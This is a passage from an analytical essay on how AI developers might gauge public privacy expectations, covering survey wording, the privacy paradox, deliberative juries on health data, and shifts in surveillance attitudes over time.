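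Roser included only surveys that recruited people at random. To show what can go wrong otherwise, he cites a poll open to anyone who signed up, in which one in five respondents under 30 endorsed the claim that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew asked a randomly recruited panel the same question, only 3% endorsed it. Many of the privacy surveys that researchers have turned into rules used Mechanical Turk or similar services, and careful wording can't correct for who signs up to those.

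The survey of ChatGPT users offers a small test of how wording affects answers about training data. Some vignettes gave the purpose as "training future models" and others as "improving users' experience with AI". A company could honestly use either phrase for much the same practice. Ratings did not differ detectably between the two, which is encouraging, although participants who skimmed would also have produced this result.

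An AI company could measure the effect of wording with a *split-ballot* experiment, which gives randomly chosen halves of a sample different versions of a question. One half might read that the company "learns from your conversations to improve its assistant", and the other that it "keeps copies of your conversations and trains AI on them". If both halves objected to this training more than to storing conversations for the user's own benefit, the company could rely on that ranking. But if 45% accepted the first version and 25% the second, it would have no good reason to report either figure as the public's view.

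Rankings seem to change less than levels when the question format changes. In the *New York Times* experiment, the three behaviours that people admitted to most often were the same, in the same order, whether the question was direct or indirect. The three rarest were also the same, though two of them swapped places. Much of this reflects how common the behaviours are. The students' ratings of intrusiveness are better evidence, because the gap between tame and intrusive questions was much larger than the effect of the page. Rankings can still change with format, however. The recipient of the data was among the strongest influences in several vignette surveys but had no detectable effect in the one about ChatGPT.

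Majorities are usable if they are large enough, and the gift card results give some idea of how large. Among shoppers who started with no card, 64% took the identified one, compared with 48% of those who started with the anonymous card. A different starting point was therefore enough to overturn a majority of nearly two-thirds, which is about the minimum that Abdi and colleagues required for their rules on voice assistants. Their finding on advertising agencies, where 86% of answers were "unacceptable", is safer. It would still be 60% after a shift of 26 percentage points, the largest at the mall when measured from the shoppers who started with no card. Answers to other questions may not shift by similar amounts, so a developer would need to test each important question.

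The prices people state are too unstable to use when they can differ by a factor of sixteen depending on who is paying. Cut-offs on a rating scale are also unstable, because a change of wording that shifts every rating by a few points can move a practice from forbidden to permitted. The survey answers also don't determine where the cut-off should be, so someone has to choose it.

A ranking may be all the assistant needs for the email about the walking holiday. It has to send the organiser something, so it can choose the draft people like best, and PrivacyAlign's comparisons between pairs of messages suit this. The developer deciding whether to train on the friend's message, however, can choose not to use it. Learning that people prefer training to selling the message to advertisers wouldn't tell the developer whether they accept training at all. A yes-or-no answer to that question could easily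 depend on how the survey described the training.

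## The gap between what people say and what they do

A developer who doubts that survey answers can settle whether to train on conversations could look at people's behavior instead. Many people who call their chatbot conversations private still type their symptoms and debts into them, which is an instance of the privacy paradox. A company could argue from this that it needn't follow the survey answers, since the respondents don't act on them either.

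*Privacy attitudes and privacy behaviour* (2015) gives a typical example of this gap. Internet users say in surveys that they are highly concerned about their privacy, but participants in a study by Carrascal and colleagues valued their browsing history at about €7, the price of a Big Mac meal.

### The early experiments

One of the first experiments to compare privacy attitudes with behaviour took place in Berlin in December 2000. Spiekermann, Grossklags and Berendt (2001), in *E-privacy in 2nd Generation E-Commerce*, had 206 volunteers, nearly all of them students, shop online for a camera or a winter jacket. Buyers spent their own money, but a lottery gave one participant in ten the right to a 60% discount. Participants first filled in a questionnaire about privacy. In the shop, an animated assistant called Luci offered to ask them up to 56 questions and recommend products based on their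 answers. Some questions were about the product, such as how strong a zoom they wanted, but others had little to do with it, such as how photogenic or conceited they thought they were. Every question had a "no answer" button.

The researchers grouped 171 of the participants by their questionnaire answers. They classed 30% as privacy "fundamentalists" and 24% as only marginally concerned, with two groups in between. Whatever their concerns, most participants answered a majority of Luci's questions, including highly personal ones. They had each signed one of two privacy statements beforehand, and which one they signed made no difference to how much they disclosed. One statement described their rights under European law and said a reputable company would receive the data. The other said the data would go to an anonymous organisation, and that the researchers didn't know what it would do with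 them.

It is less clear that participants acted against their own views. The researchers had told them that the search engine needed truthful answers to work properly, so some may have answered to get a good recommendation or to help with a university study. The evidence that the questions were intrusive also came from other people, 39 raters who in an earlier test judged about a third of the camera questions to be relatively illegitimate. A shopper may not have minded telling Luci that she was photogenic, and still have cared a great deal about keeping her address private.

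Later experiments found similar gaps. Acquisti and Grossklags (2003) proposed an experiment to separate the possible causes. Cofone's *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* cites a later study of theirs in which nearly 90% of respondents said they were highly concerned about privacy, and almost 90% agreed to give their full name and address for a loyalty card. Beresford, Kübler and Preibusch offered participants two otherwise identical shops, one of which asked for more sensitive information. Participants tended to choose the cheaper shop, and showed no preference when the prices were the same.

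But people do choose privacy in some experiments. Cofone also reviews studies in which shoppers could see how well each website protected their data, either in the search results or in a prominent privacy policy. These shoppers preferred the more protective websites and would pay extra to buy from them. Behaviour therefore depends on presentation too, so a developer who uses behaviour instead of surveys still has to account for wording and defaults.

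### How strong the link is

The word "paradox" covers two claims. The first is that concern and behaviour are unrelated, so worried people protect themselves no more than anybody else. The second is that people in general disclose more than their stated views suggest. The first could be false and the second true if worried people disclosed somewhat less than others but still more than their stated views suggest.

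Later research mostly contradicts the first claim. *Disentangling the Paradox of the Privacy Paradox on Social Media* (Wang, Dienlin and Metzger, 2026) cites two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. Baruh and colleagues (2017) found that privacy concern was unrelated to whether people used social media, but related to how much they shared there and whether they took protective measures. Kim and colleagues (2023) found that more concerned people intended to protect themselves more, and did. Dienlin and colleagues (2023) surveyed the same people three times and found that those whose concern had risen shared less than before. This is better evidence that concern affects behaviour, because it compares the same people over time.

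However, the link between privacy concern and protective behaviour is weak. Wang and colleagues surveyed 1,398 American social media users in 2023, asking separately about privacy from other people, such as relatives and employers, and from institutions, such as advertisers and governments. Someone whose concern about other people was one standard deviation above average was predicted to be 0.22 standard deviations above average in protecting themselves from other people. For institutions, the figure was 0.24. The simple correlations were 0.21 and 0.25, so concern accounts for only about 4% to 6% of the differences in behaviour between people.

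Wang and colleagues conclude that there was no evidence of a paradox, which is right for the first claim. Their survey can't test the second, because it has no common scale for comparing how much people worry with how much they protect themselves. It also relied on self-reported behaviour. People who like to appear careful might exaggerate both their concern and their precautions, which would strengthen the apparent link.

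Early studies may have found so little partly because they asked the wrong questions. The legal scholar Daniel Solove, whose argument Cofone summarises, holds that the paradox comes from confusing general attitudes with particular decisions. A man can care deeply about privacy and still give a shop his address so that it can deliver a parcel. His decision depends on these details, so his general attitude is a poor guide to it.

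The evidence on measurement supports Solove. Psychologists expect an attitude to predict an action only when both are measured for the same act, audience and setting. Early studies often failed to match them, for example by using worry about "online privacy" to predict whether people used their real names on a website. Wang and colleagues report that Masur (2023) found that worry about companies using disclosed information to personalise content predicted sharing better than a general worry about being recorded. A question about "privacy and AI" is therefore unlikely to predict what people do, or to give developers a rule for handling personal data.

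Research on AI devices is less consistent. Wang and colleagues cite a study of voice assistants in which users who worried more did not disclose less, and a study of smart speakers in which users who worried more were more likely to take precautions, such as turning the speaker off during private conversations or deleting its recordings.

### What people tell chatbots

Tran and colleagues, who found only small effects of consent and anonymity in their vignettes, also asked their 300 ChatGPT users what they talked about. Although 82% called chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive, 47.0% had discussed health and wellness, 35.3% personal finances and 12.7% legal matters. So at least 29% of the sample called such conversations sensitive and had discussed health in them. On average, participants also doubted that their conversations would stay private, so few can have disclosed things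 because they felt completely safe.

These figures don't show that people ignored their own views. Someone can call information sensitive and still think it's fine to share it with some people or services. "Health and wellness" also covers a request for a low-salt recipe, which may reveal very little. Everyone in the sample used ChatGPT, so the survey left out anyone whose worries had kept them away from it.

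On average, however, the same participants said they would not give a chatbot access to their search history, emails or device, even in return for a premium subscription worth $200. The offer was hypothetical, and people might act differently if a company made it. Still, the answer suggests that typing a question into a chatbot and giving it access to an inbox are different decisions. A developer couldn't infer from people's use of a chatbot that they would let it read their email, which the woman's assistant must do to find her friend's message.

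British surveys show a similar mixture of worry and use.

| Survey | Worry or distrust | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Verian, December 2025 | 75% concerned about irresponsible use of AI | 69% use AI, 21% at least daily |
| YouGov, December 2025 | 72% would not trust AI to act for them without approval | 34% use AI frequently, 37% never |
| EY, reported by City AM | Only 43% trust companies to manage AI-related data effectively | 50% had used AI for health or wellness in the past six months, 35% for finances |

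YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* reports that half of Britons use AI every week despite concerns about privacy and trust. In Verian's *Nearly seven in ten Britons use AI for at least one purpose* (2026), which used a randomly recruited panel, at least 44% of adults must have both used AI and been concerned about "irresponsible use", but that phrase could mean many things besides the misuse of their own data. The answers YouGov collected in December aren't contradictory either, since someone can ask a chatbot for advice every day and still want to approve anything it does. City AM's *Britain is using AI, but wants a human boss* comes closest to showing a gap between what people say and what they do, because the worry it reports is about data and some of the uses are personal.

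Counts of users also don't show how people use AI. According to King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use*, people are anxious that AI tools may compromise security and privacy, and many are cutting back. Someone who asks about a rash every week but never gives their name because of this concern would still count as a weekly user.

### Four explanations

Using a service doesn't always mean approving of how it handles personal data. The experiment with two shops is the best evidence for ignoring surveys and treating use as permission, because participants who could have protected their data at no cost didn't bother. But most real choices bundle several things together. When a man asks a chatbot about a lump on his neck, he gets an answer and the company gets a record of his question. His behaviour suggests that the answer was worth more to him than the risk. It doesn't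 show that he approves of the company keeping the record, let alone selling it, unless he could have had the same answer without that.

A second explanation is that people give in to temptation. The chatbot answers immediately, any harm would come later, and people often give too much weight to the present. If so, the views they state in a calm moment are a better guide than their behavior. A specification should follow those views and help people stick to them, for example with a setting that stops the assistant from storing health information and takes a day to switch off.

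A third explanation is that people can't judge the risk, so their choices are guesses. Cofone cites a Pew survey in which 67% of American adults said they understood little or nothing about what companies do with their data. If so, a developer should put less weight on any single decision, explain more, and let people change their minds.

Uncertainty can produce choices that look like weakness of will. Suppose a man can have $100 now or $150 in a year from a company that might go bankrupt. There is an even chance that the company is sound. If it isn't, it has a one-in-three chance of collapsing every three months. The company has about a 60% chance of lasting the year, so the promise of $150 is worth about $90 and he should take the $100. Now suppose the same company will pay him either $100 in three months or $150 in fifteen months. These promises are worth about $83 and $85, so he should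 choose the $150. His preference has changed without his being impatient or inconsistent. If the company survives the first three months, it is more likely to be sound, so the rest of the wait is less risky.

This couldn't happen if the risk were constant and he knew it. With a constant risk λ, a payment V due at time T is worth Ve^(−λT). Delaying both payments by t multiplies both values by e^(−λt), so the more valuable payment stays more valuable. An observer who assumed the man knew the risk could therefore mistake a sensible choice for a failure of self-control.

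This is harder to apply to privacy, where the uncertainty is about a harm. Cofone argues that people give a vague future harm less weight than a definite inconvenience now. Many people probably do, but the bankruptcy example doesn't establish it. Someone who doesn't know what a company will do with a medical question could just as reasonably fear the worst and not ask it. Uncertainty explains why people's choices are a poor guide to their values, but not why they err towards disclosure.

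The fourth explanation is resignation. People may want control over their data but stop trying because they believe they can't have it. Researchers call this *digital resignation*, or *privacy cynicism* when it is more hostile. It makes behaviour weaker evidence of what people want, because someone who accepts every request for data may only have given up. It can also make survey answers misleading. Which?'s *Consumer concerns about how businesses handle their data and use AI* found that 71% of consumers were worried about how businesses collect and use their data, and that others gave apathy or resignation among their reasons for not worrying. Treating everyone who isn't worried as content would therefore misclassify some people.

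The evidence on whether resignation weakens the link between concern and behaviour is mixed. Van Ooijen and colleagues (2024) found that people who felt more vulnerable to data breaches protected themselves more if they weren't cynical, but less if they were. Wang and colleagues expected a similar result, but in their survey concern was slightly more closely related to protective behaviour among the more cynical. Their three-item cynicism scale used statements about lack of motivation, such as "I am not particularly motivated to protect my private information online." People might agree because they think protection is hopeless or because they don't care, and only the first is resignation. To tell these apart, researchers should ask people whether they approve of a practice and, separately, whether they think they could avoid it.

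### Paying to decide later

Cofone ran a field experiment to test whether temptation or uncertainty better explains people's choices. People who know that they give in to temptation should be willing to pay to commit themselves in advance, much as a gambler might leave their credit card at home. People who lack information should instead be willing to pay for the flexibility to decide once they learn more.

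Americans recruited through the survey company Qualtrics answered a few questions about coffee, then chose between a smaller Starbucks voucher that kept their details private and a larger one that required them to let a website publish their name and favourite drink. They could choose at once or wait a week for an email with more details about the website. Every voucher arrived a week after that email, so choosing early didn't get them the voucher any sooner.

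The 357 valid responses came from three groups. In the control group, the vouchers were worth $5 and $7 no matter when people chose. In the second group, both vouchers were worth a dollar less if people waited to choose, and in the third, both were worth a dollar less if people chose immediately.

| Group | People | Chose privacy at once | Chose disclosure at once | Waited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
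| No charge | 119 | 25.2% | 52.9% | 21.8% |
| Waiting cost $1 | 118 | 20.3% | 65.3% | 14.4% |
| Choosing at once cost $1 | 120 | 10.0% | 29.2% | 60.8% |

Cofone first compares the 14.4% who gave up a dollar to wait with the 10.0% who gave up a dollar to lock in privacy. This is the most direct test of the two explanations, and it slightly favours the uncertainty explanation. But those percentages represent 17 and 12 people, and a difference that large would arise by chance about three times in ten.

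Cofone relies more on how each charge changed behaviour. Charging for an immediate choice raised the share who waited by 39 percentage points and cut the share who locked in privacy from 25.2% to 10.0%, both statistically significant changes. Charging for waiting reduced the share who waited by only 7 points, which was not statistically significant. Cofone concludes that people valued flexibility more than commitment, and therefore that uncertainty was the main influence on their decisions.

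A simpler explanation for the large shift is that many people in the third group may have waited because it got them a dollar more for the same voucher. The small shift in the second group is also unsurprising, because only about a fifth of people waited even when waiting was free, which left few who could change their minds.

In the table's third group, 29.2% gave up a dollar to choose disclosure at once, although they could have made the same choice a week later and been paid more. Neither explanation fits them, because they weren't protecting themselves from a temptation to disclose or keeping their options open. Presumably they wanted to be finished, or hadn't read the offer closely. Cofone's estimates of what people would pay for flexibility leave them out, so the printed shares add up to only about 71%. When they are included, 39.2% gave up a dollar to decide at once, nearly three times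 the share who gave up a dollar to wait.

The experiment provides some evidence against temptation as an explanation, because at most one person in ten would pay a dollar to commit to privacy, and some of those probably just wanted to finish too. But people who don't foresee their own lapses wouldn't pay for commitment either, so the experiment can't rule out temptation in them. The printed materials may also have confused people about what a choice would cost, because they promise everyone a "$6 or a $9 gift card" at the start and then offer different amounts.

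Cofone deliberately used harmless information, and the follow-up email revealed little except that the website would list names and drinks. A person describing symptoms to a chatbot faces much more uncertainty, so flexibility might be worth far more to them. They also get an answer within seconds, whereas nobody in the experiment got anything for two weeks, so temptation would have more chance to affect the chatbot user. Cofone accepts that people may be tempted to use an app that then collects their data, which is close to what happens with a chatbot. The experiment is too small and too different from using a chatbot to establish why people tell AI systems about their health.

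Letting people change their minds is still a good idea, because it helps them whether they were tempted or uninformed. Cofone recommends clearer information about data practices and a right to erasure that would extend to language models' output in response to a person's name. A company can delete a saved conversation on request, but removing its effect from a model already trained on it is much harder. Permission to train on data should therefore require stronger evidence than permission to store it.

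### What disclosure leaves open

All four explanations concern why people share information, but a specification also has to cover what the recipient does with it. The friend with Parkinson's disease willingly told the woman about his diagnosis in writing, but that doesn't mean he is willing to let just anyone know. Under contextual integrity, the norms that applied when he wrote to her still apply after she reads his message.

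A user can ask a chatbot about a lump and, without contradicting themselves, believe that the company shouldn't sell the conversation. There is a paradox only if telling one recipient something means giving up any say in where it goes next, and people don't seem to think it does. Even people Westin would classify as "unconcerned" about privacy objected to uses of data described in Martin and Nissenbaum's vignettes.

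Sharing personal data can still be evidence of acceptance under some conditions. Suppose a company states prominently that it will train on conversations, and also offers a version that doesn't, which is equally good and has the same price. If most users chose the first version, that would be a good reason to think they accept training, especially if they had to make an active choice. Ordinary use of a chatbot meets few of these conditions.

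Despite the gap, stated expectations and behaviour are each good evidence for some questions, though not for all. If people say they would never discuss their health with a chatbot and then do, their behaviour shows that their prediction was wrong. But their continued use of a chatbot doesn't show they are wrong to say that the company ought not to train on what they tell it.

A developer who finds that users' survey answers conflict with their behaviour on a specific practice could run a trial in which users see what will happen to their data and can refuse without losing the service. If most agree, the survey question was probably misleading or too abstract. If most refuse, their earlier use of the service was not good evidence of consent.

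Such a trial would not settle what to do with the friend's diagnosis, because it would measure the woman's behaviour and not his. Under a rule based on what people do, his silence would count as agreement.

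## What people say after learning the facts and deliberating

A trial can show what users accept once they see what will happen to their data, but most survey respondents have never seen this. Suppose a survey asks whether an AI company may let its assistant "learn from" the message about Parkinson's disease. That could mean remembering the message, training a model on it, or inferring something nobody wrote down, such as that the friend may soon have to stop driving. Someone who doesn't know the difference gives a single answer for all three, and could just as easily object to a harmless practice as accept a harmful one.

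When the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) asked 319 Americans what kind of data large language models use, only 12.0% answered correctly.

Deliberative methods try to give people the knowledge they lack before counting their answers. Organisers recruit a group that resembles the population and give it evidence that outsiders have checked for balance. Participants question experts, discuss what they have heard, and answer the same questions at the start and the end. A *citizens' jury* usually has one or two dozen members, who meet for several days and write joint recommendations. A *deliberative poll* is larger. Its participants fill in questionnaires instead of producing a collective verdict, according to the Scottish Health Council's *Citizens Jury Literature Review* (2017).

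### The English juries on health records

In January 2016, two juries of 17 people from Greater Manchester considered how far patients should control the use of their health records. Tully, Bozentko and colleagues chose the jurors from 355 eligible applicants, as they report in *Investigating the Extent to Which Patients Should Control Access to Patient Records* (2018). They matched each jury to the census on gender, age, ethnicity and education, and to a national survey on attitudes to data sharing, so that neither jury would by chance consist mostly of supporters or opponents of sharing. Jurors received £400 for three days, according to the Jefferson Center's *Health Record Privacy in the UK*.

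The jurors had to imagine that a National Health Service (NHS) body wanted to link patients' records from their family doctors and hospitals, for research and to check the quality of care. The linked records would leave out names and addresses, but a small risk would remain that somebody could identify a patient. The jurors had to decide whether the NHS body should be allowed to create these records and who should have access to them.

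On the first day, a doctor explained what patient records contain and an official from the data-protection regulator explained the law. On the second day, a researcher argued for wider use of the records, a privacy campaigner argued for more patient control, and an ethicist presented arguments on both sides. The jurors spent more than half their time in discussion.

Nobody answered "no" to the first question in either questionnaire, so the jurors mostly disagreed about conditions. Beforehand, 20 of the 34 wanted patients to be able to opt out, and 10 wanted the body to include only patients who opted in. Afterwards, 23 chose opt-out and 4 chose opt-in. (Tully and colleagues' summary gives 24 and 6, perhaps because they reclassified some answers written under "other".) Eight of the ten who first chose opt-in switched to opt-out. The jurors' most popular argument for opt-out was that it would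 include more people and so make the research more accurate.

Opinions about access changed more.

| Who would get access, and why | In favour before (of 34) | In favour after |
|---|---|---|
| NHS staff deciding which services to fund | 17 | 32 |
| NHS staff researching whether doctors prescribe appropriately | 29 | 32 |
| University staff researching the same thing | 23 | 29 |
| A drug company considering research on an untreatable genetic disease | 12 | 22 |
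| Local authorities planning care homes | 10 | 16 |
| A private company comparing deaths after surgery for a hospital | 6 | 16 |
| An insurer setting premiums | 2 | 4 |

After learning more, the jurors still overwhelmingly refused the insurer access, but support for the drug company rose from a minority to a majority. Both juries wrote that access should depend on whether its main purpose was to benefit the public, and they applied this to companies too.

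The totals also don't show that some people changed their minds in opposite directions. In the second jury, six people would have given local authorities access before the discussions and six afterwards, but three had switched to supporting access and three to opposing it. They had all heard the same evidence, so they probably weighed it by different values. More information therefore won't always produce more agreement.

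In a second jury project, 17 people met in Manchester for three days in January 2018 to decide when patients would reasonably expect the health service to share their information. The National Data Guardian's *Talking with citizens about expectations for data sharing and privacy* describes the scenarios they considered, which followed a fictional patient, Anita, after she saw her doctor about an eye problem. In every scenario except one, most jurors thought she would reasonably expect her information to be shared. The exception was a scenario in which the doctor met her husband and discussed her case with him.

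One scenario involved giving data to a university to develop AI software. Relatively many jurors were unsure about this or expected privacy at the start, but a majority were comfortable with it by the end. They also came to accept using a patient's information to help diagnose somebody else. Several jurors still expected privacy when administrative staff handled the data, because they thought such staff might see more of the record than necessary.

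The facilitators repeatedly reminded the jurors to consider what Anita could reasonably expect, but the jurors tended to discuss whether the purpose was good. Even with three days of help, they did not keep expectations about what will happen separate from expectations about what should happen, so respondents to a brief survey question about what people "reasonably expect" are unlikely to do so.

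### Deliberation about AI

In November 2025, the Stanford lab and Meta ran two deliberative polls on AI glasses, which can process and record what the wearer sees. One poll involved 319 Americans and the other 261 Indians. The figures for the Indian poll are in a separate report (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026). Participants read briefing materials, talked in small groups by video and questioned panels of experts.

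| Answer | US before | US after | India before | India after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supports glasses that always process the surroundings and decide what to capture | 18.2% | 16.0% | 52.5% | 39.4% |
| Opposes such glasses | 54.7% | 72.7% | 30.1% | 51.8% |
| Supports glasses that decide what to capture but ask first | 41.3% | 46.0% | 70.1% | 76.1% |
| Supports capture only at the wearer's direction | 72.5% | 85.5% | 81.0% | 81.2% |
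| Supports letting governments decide how people use the glasses in public | 31.6% | 38.9% | 64.9% | 74.1% |

In India, most participants supported always-on capture at first, but most opposed it after a few discussions. A company that had polled them beforehand could have claimed their permission for a practice that most of them came to oppose. In the United States, support hardly changed, and opposition grew mainly because fewer people were undecided or in the middle. Participants in both countries worried about recording people who might not want to be recorded.

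Deliberation did not bring the two countries to agreement on the role of government or remove every tension within a country. In India, 71.4% agreed after deliberating that people should decide for themselves how to use the glasses in public, guided by social norms. At least 45% of participants there must have supported both this and letting the government decide. The two views can be compatible if the government only sets limits, but the answers don't specify those limits.

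The American participants learned a lot about terminology. The share who could identify an accurate description of "frontier AI" rose from 51.2% to 78.7%. But the share who correctly answered the question about what data language models use rose only from 12.0% to 13.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This does little to undermine their opinion of glasses that record without asking, because people can object to those without understanding how models are trained. It would be a serious weakness if a developer based a rule about training data on the same group's views.

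Another forum that month considered AI agents. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, 503 Americans and Indians took part, and the industry partners included Meta, Microsoft and PayPal. Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical and financial ones, but were more open to these if the agent protected privacy or asked for approval before completing an action. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, they also preferred agents to ask users about cultural norms rather than infer them from a user's location or language.

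An earlier forum, in October 2024, was more relevant to the case of the friend's diagnosis. About 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey discussed how agents should behave. Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* reports that the participants preferred users to actively choose what an agent remembers, rather than have memory on by default. They also found it more acceptable for an agent to help with a user's relationships if the other person knew about it. That counts against an assistant that reads the friend's message without his knowledge.

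### Small groups, organisers and witnesses

Thirty-four jurors are too few to estimate national opinion. Even in a random sample of that size, a result of two-thirds would have a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. The jurors were also volunteers, and most came from one employment website. Deliberative polls have more participants, but their samples can still be unrepresentative. In the Indian poll on glasses, 63% of participants lived in cities and about 45% were graduates, although most Indians live in rural areas.

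Tully and colleagues reply that they didn't intend their results to be statistically general. They wanted to learn what informed people want and why, and reasons can apply to new cases in a way that percentages can't. Holding two juries partly tested whether the results would repeat. When they voted yes or no on whether the NHS body could create the records, the first jury was unanimous and the second split 13 to 4. A difference that large between the juries would arise by chance about one time in ten. Both juries gave similar reasons about access, so the reasons seem more reliable than the vote counts.

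Researchers can also check a jury's findings against a survey. Connected by Data's *Citizens' Jury* describes an Ada Lovelace Institute project that did this with three juries on NHS data and a representative survey of 2,000 people. Agreement between the two is reassuring, but if they disagree, it is hard to tell whether the jurors were unusual to begin with or changed their views because of what they learned.

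Organisers can influence the outcome without trying to. Oswald (2016), one of the team behind the January 2016 juries, warned that bias could enter through "every little choice". The team had an independent panel review the design and the choice of witnesses, and asked jurors each day whether anyone had tried to influence them. Most jurors saw no bias, but a few did, mainly in the expert evidence. One came to suspect that the jury was meant to make data linkage look legitimate.

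Later juries gave more reason for this suspicion. Connected Health Cities (2017), a health-data programme in the north of England, held two juries of 18 people in November 2016. *Commercial use of health data* lists the programme's director as a witness, who presented its plans for using data. The programme's director of public engagement appeared as an "impartial" witness. The engagement director may have been fair, but someone whose employer needs public support shouldn't be the neutral source of facts.

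Using two juries doesn't solve this problem, because both of the January juries heard the same five witnesses. Comparing them can show whether different jurors reach the same verdict, but not whether different evidence would change it. A better test would give similar groups different but equally qualified witnesses. If the groups still reached the same verdict, it would be harder to attribute that verdict to the choice of witnesses.

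Meta sells AI glasses, so it had a commercial interest in the results of the 2025 polls. Participants rejected always-on capture, which suggests that the results weren't simply what suited Meta. But 20% of the American participants agreed that the discussion platform sometimes tried to influence their group. The choice of proposals probably mattered more. All three proposals about capture gave control to either the wearer or the glasses, and none gave bystanders a say, even though participants repeatedly raised bystanders' privacy.

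The polls also had control groups, who answered both questionnaires without deliberating. These can show whether opinions would have changed anyway, for example because of the news. But the American report compares the two groups' opinions only before the event, so readers can't subtract any change in the control group from the changes in the table.

### Actual and informed expectations

Deliberation also creates a gap between the participants and everyone else. An *actual expectation* is what people believe or judge now, with what they already know. An *informed expectation* is what they would believe or judge if they knew the relevant facts and had time to think. A jury's verdict after three days is the actual expectation of its 17 members. For everyone else, it is only an estimate of their informed expectation, and it depends partly on which facts the organisers considered relevant.

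So a developer who relies on a jury can truthfully say only that a group of people somewhat like its users accepted the practice after learning about it, not that its users expect it. That may be a better reason to think the practice is acceptable, but it doesn't stop users from being surprised. A person who doesn't know that an assistant reads incoming messages won't think to phone instead of writing, no matter how many jurors would approve of the practice.

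Tully and colleagues acknowledge that jurors don't usually answer to the public for their decisions, and that it's unclear whether people would accept a verdict from better-informed peers. A panel convened by an AI company has neither the legal authority nor the established procedures that support the criminal juries and medical research ethics committees people already rely on. Jurors also seem wary of leaving such decisions to the organisation in charge. NIHR ARC Greater Manchester's *Citizens’ Juries on Health Data Sharing in a Pandemic* reports that only 6% of jurors in three English juries favoured this, and most wanted an independent body of experts and lay people to review the data-sharing schemes.

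Using informed expectations instead of actual ones can reverse a rule in either direction. Before deliberating, most of the English jurors would have refused the drug company, and most of the Indian participants would have permitted always-on glasses, but both majorities reversed afterwards. A developer free to choose could get permission in both cases by using the informed answer in the first and the uninformed answer in the second.

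To prevent this, the developer could forbid any practice that informed people reject, but require more than informed approval to permit one. It would also have to tell the people affected and let them refuse. This would rule out some useful projects, and a researcher might object that people who never read notices would block work they would support if they understood it. The English juries preferred an opt-out scheme, which answers much of this objection because people who ignore the notice stay in.

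Approval also applies only to the use that people discussed, under the conditions they attached. Meta's *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) reports that most participants at a 2023 forum accepted chatbots using past conversations as long as people were informed. Meta says in *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI* that the results informed its strategy on what chatbots can remember. In October 2025 it announced that it would also use people's conversations with its chatbots to personalise advertising. In a letter published by EPIC (2025), an American privacy group, 36 organisations asked the Federal Trade Commission to suspend the plan. Approval of a chatbot's memory doesn't settle that dispute, because advertising is a different purpose.

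If a jury approved of assistants reading messages as long as everyone affected could refuse, its approval wouldn't cover the friend's message, because the company may have no way to let him refuse.

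## How expectations change with events and exposure

Even if a jury approves the exact practice a company plans, public expectations may later change. A company that asked the public in 2026 whether assistants may read incoming messages might get a different answer if it asked again in 2031. Whether it should then change its rule depends partly on why the answer changed.

When public acceptance of a data practice changes, people may be reacting to an event, such as a leak of medical records, and may return to their earlier views once it fades from the news. Or younger people with different views may have replaced older ones, without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 30% of older adults and 70% of younger adults accept the practice. If younger adults replace older ones in a tenth of the population, overall acceptance rises by four percentage points. People may also have got used to the practice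 by living with it (habituation). That is the most worrying explanation for a rule based on expectations, because companies control how much exposure people get.

When each survey questions a new sample, researchers can't tell whether expectations changed because people got used to a practice, because they reacted to events, or because younger generations replaced older ones. A *panel study*, which questions the same people again, rules out the replacement of generations. To separate the other two explanations, researchers also need to compare people who have lived with the practice and people who haven't, over the same period.

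### Terrorism and the pandemic

Several attitudes to surveillance were more favourable in the United States right after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but the effect weakened over the following months and years, according to Best and colleagues (2006), cited by Gerdon (2024) in *Attitudes on Data Use for Public Benefit*. *Public Opinion Data on U.S. Attitudes Toward Government Counterterrorism Efforts* (Corning and Singer, 2008) collects polls in which Harris Interactive asked Americans about new powers for investigating suspected terrorists.

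| Date | Support more monitoring of mobile phones and email | Support more cameras in public places |
|---|---|---|
| September 2001 | 54% | 63% |
| March 2002 | 44% | 58% |
| February 2004 | 36% | 61% |
| June 2005 | 37% | 59% |
| February 2006 | 44% | 67% |
| July 2006 | 52% | 70% |

Corning and Singer think the rise in 2006 was probably a response to the London bombings of July 2005, after which camera footage helped identify the bombers. A government that followed the majority would have expanded phone and email monitoring in 2001, stopped by 2005 and started again in 2006.

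News about surveillance can push opinion the other way. Security Magazine's *56% of Americans Concerned Over Privacy Rights and NSA Surveillance* (2013) reports that, after leaks about the National Security Agency's data gathering, 56% of those polled were more worried that the government would go too far in violating privacy. Just after the 2001 attacks, 55% had worried that it wouldn't go far enough in monitoring potential terrorists.

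To measure changes like these, pollsters have to keep their wording the same. The Pew Research Center asked some Americans about letting the government monitor "your personal telephone calls and e-mails", and asked others the same question without the word "your". In August 2002, 22% supported the first version and 33% the second. In December 2006, the figures were 22% and 34%. A pollster who had dropped the word between the two surveys would have reported a rise of 12 points, even though support for each version had changed by at most one point.

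The pandemic had a more selective effect. *Individual Acceptance of Using Health Data for Private and Public Benefit* (Gerdon, Nissenbaum and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of Germans from July 2019, repeated in spring 2020, with 3,502 respondents in all. It asked about several uses of health data, including stopping the spread of a virus. Acceptance of using personal health data against an outbreak rose notably between the two surveys, while acceptance in several other scenarios barely changed. Germans had become more willing to allow a use whose purpose now seemed urgent, but were no less concerned about privacy in general.

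Studies from other countries that Gerdon cites also suggest that people's reactions were specific and sometimes brief. In the United States, Goetzen and colleagues (2022) found that acceptance of using fitness-tracker data for medical research rose between 2019 and 2020 and stayed higher, while acceptance of the government collecting data to fight terrorism fell. In Poland, Wnuk and colleagues (2021) found that acceptance of surveillance technologies declined between May and December 2020, even during a severe second wave of infections.

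An emergency may also raise acceptance without creating a majority. In July 2020, researchers presented 3,547 American adults with nine scenarios for sharing digital data. Penn LDI's *U.S. Public Skeptical of Sharing Digital Data for COVID-19 Control* reports that most would not favour using such data for public health, even during the pandemic.

If people accept a practice because of an emergency, their acceptance is a reason to permit it during that emergency. A developer who won approval in 2020 to pass users' symptoms to health authorities would need to ask again once the emergency ended.

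### When the average stays the same

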